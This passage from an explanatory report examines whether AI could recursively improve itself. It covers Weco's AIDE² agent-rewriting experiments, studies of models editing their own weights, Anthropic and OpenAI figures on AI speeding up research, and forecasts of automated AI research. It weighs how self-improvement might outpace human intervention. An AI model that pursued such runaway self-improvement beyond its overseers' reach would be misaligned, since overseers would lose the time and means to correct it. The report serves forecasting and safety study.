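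In eight days, the outer agent tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of Weco's own product, which people had spent two years developing. The final agent also matched or beat the product on four benchmarks that were not used in the search. One of them was about weather forecasting, which none of the search's tasks covered.

The original agent always built on its best solution so far and reread its whole history at every step. The final agent divides its attempts among five styles, such as conservative changes and aggressive rewrites, and tries a different style on its best solution every five steps. It reads a short summary of its history, which makes its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, so a fixed budget covers more attempts. It also has a rule meant to stop it from choosing lucky results, but Srikanth and colleagues found that the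 rule had never changed a choice. These are mostly good ideas for organising a search, and none is a new learning method.

Weco's three complete runs produced seven, two and four improvements, an average of 4.3. This is close to the 4.2 records that 100 independent draws would be expected to produce after the first draw, so the seven improvements in the most successful run do not by themselves show that one discovery sped up the next. The timing in that run is more encouraging. Five of its improvements came after the first 25 candidates, compared with about 1.4 expected from independent draws. Building on earlier rewrites probably helped, though the weaker results in the other two runs make this less certain.

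In all these runs, Weco's human-designed product acted as the outer agent. Each accepted rewrite improved the agent that the product was editing, but the product never changed, so no discovery could make the next one easier to propose. In what it calls the ignition test, Weco had the agent from step 47 do the rewriting instead and compared it with the product, over three runs of 50 steps each.

The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the product. The self-improved agent seemed to reach that level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to tell. The first search had also finished at 0.778, so all of them may have been approaching the limit of these tasks, or of Gemini 3 Flash, the small model that powered every inner agent. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), an article about the July announcement, quotes Weco as saying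 "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

### Editing weights directly

The Darwin Gödel Machine, hyperagents and AIDE² all change the code around a language model, not its weights. In the scenario, a system would use its new learning method to train a successor, and a full-length training run takes months. That delay could give people time to intervene, as the late neutrons did in Yudkowsky's reactor. A model that could usefully edit its own weights might avoid much of this delay.

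In studies from November 2026, language models edited network weights directly. Each self-editing session started from the original weights, so no session could build on the previous one's gains. The studies are therefore evidence of what a model can do in one session, but not of whether the improvements would compound. Testing that would require keeping the edited model and having it make the next set of edits.

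### Research speed inside the laboratories

The loop already runs within AI companies, but with people in it. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks both the eightfold and fourfold figures overstate the real gain.

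Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to take a program that trains a small AI model and make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times faster. But the comparison between models is fair, and it shows large progress on tasks with a clear goal and a reliable score.

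Choosing what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time.

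A large speedup in one part of research also has a limited effect on the whole. If AI makes a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup:

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Its models write code faster than people can review it, and its staff have more ideas than they can pursue.

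In OpenAI's November report on its own research, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If a researcher's job consisted entirely of such tasks, and the completed ones took no human time, the work would go about 1.9 times as fast. The remaining tasks may also matter most, since OpenAI's staff still came up with most of the ideas behind its latest models.

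If AI were already greatly accelerating AI research, models should be improving faster. Anthropic says they are, because the length of the tasks they can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, when it used to double every seven. Its own examples are less convincing. Claude models went from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to 90-minute tasks a year later, a 22-fold increase, and then to 12-hour tasks after another year, an eightfold increase. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown. But even a clear acceleration would not prove that AI had caused it, because companies were also using far more compute.

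### Forecasts and the reasons behind them

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. Some estimate when AI systems will be able to take over AI research, as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Others estimate how fast AI would progress after that.

| Forecaster | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers arrives in 2027 | likely |
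| Jack Clark | An AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 | above 60% |
| Jeff Clune | Self-improving AI within two years, or within five | 10%, or 50% |
| Tom Davidson | Software becomes 100,000 times as efficient in under a year on fixed hardware | 10% to 40% |
| Forethought | After full automation, three years of AI progress in one year, or ten years in one | 60%, or 20% |

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", published a forecast in "Q3.5 Timelines Update" that assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author who expected the AI it forecasts soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. It is therefore only as reliable as measurements like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, which show large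 gains in coding but much less certain gains in discovery.

Clark expects the trend in AI abilities to continue and perhaps speed up. Anthropic's essay, which he co-wrote, argues that this would be enough for faster progress even without great discoveries or good research judgement, because most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People could choose the direction while AI systems did the rest. This route is plausible, but it differs from the scenario in this report, in which an AI system finds a far more powerful learning method by search. The essay also considers a stall in progress, which might take a new architecture to replace the Transformer to overcome, but Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely.

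Forethought estimates that the effective compute behind AI, counting both better software and more chips, has been growing about tenfold a year, so the 100,000-fold gain in Davidson's forecast equals about five years of progress. Forethought's model gives a 60% chance of at least three years' progress in one year and a 20% chance of at least ten, so Davidson's range of 10% to 40% is similar or slightly more cautious. Both forecasts depend heavily on how well thinking can replace experiments. Forethought's model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that a shortage of compute can't put a ceiling on progress.

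Peter Bentley doubts that the loop would get going because it would need better hardware and real-world testing. The hardware reason is weaker, since a learning method with a large compute multiplier would work on chips the developer already owns. Testing is a more serious obstacle. A computer can quickly measure how well a small model predicts text, but finding out whether a new system can run a long research programme may take as long as the programme itself.

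Forethought thinks that AI won't make 30 years of progress in one year without a major paradigm shift. At tenfold a year, that would be a gain of 30 orders of magnitude, far above the upper limit on software gains in Forethought's model. The only likely way around this limit is a new kind of AI that improves greatly without much more effective compute. The discovery in this scenario could be that kind of AI, but the model extrapolates from past trends and leaves such a discovery out.
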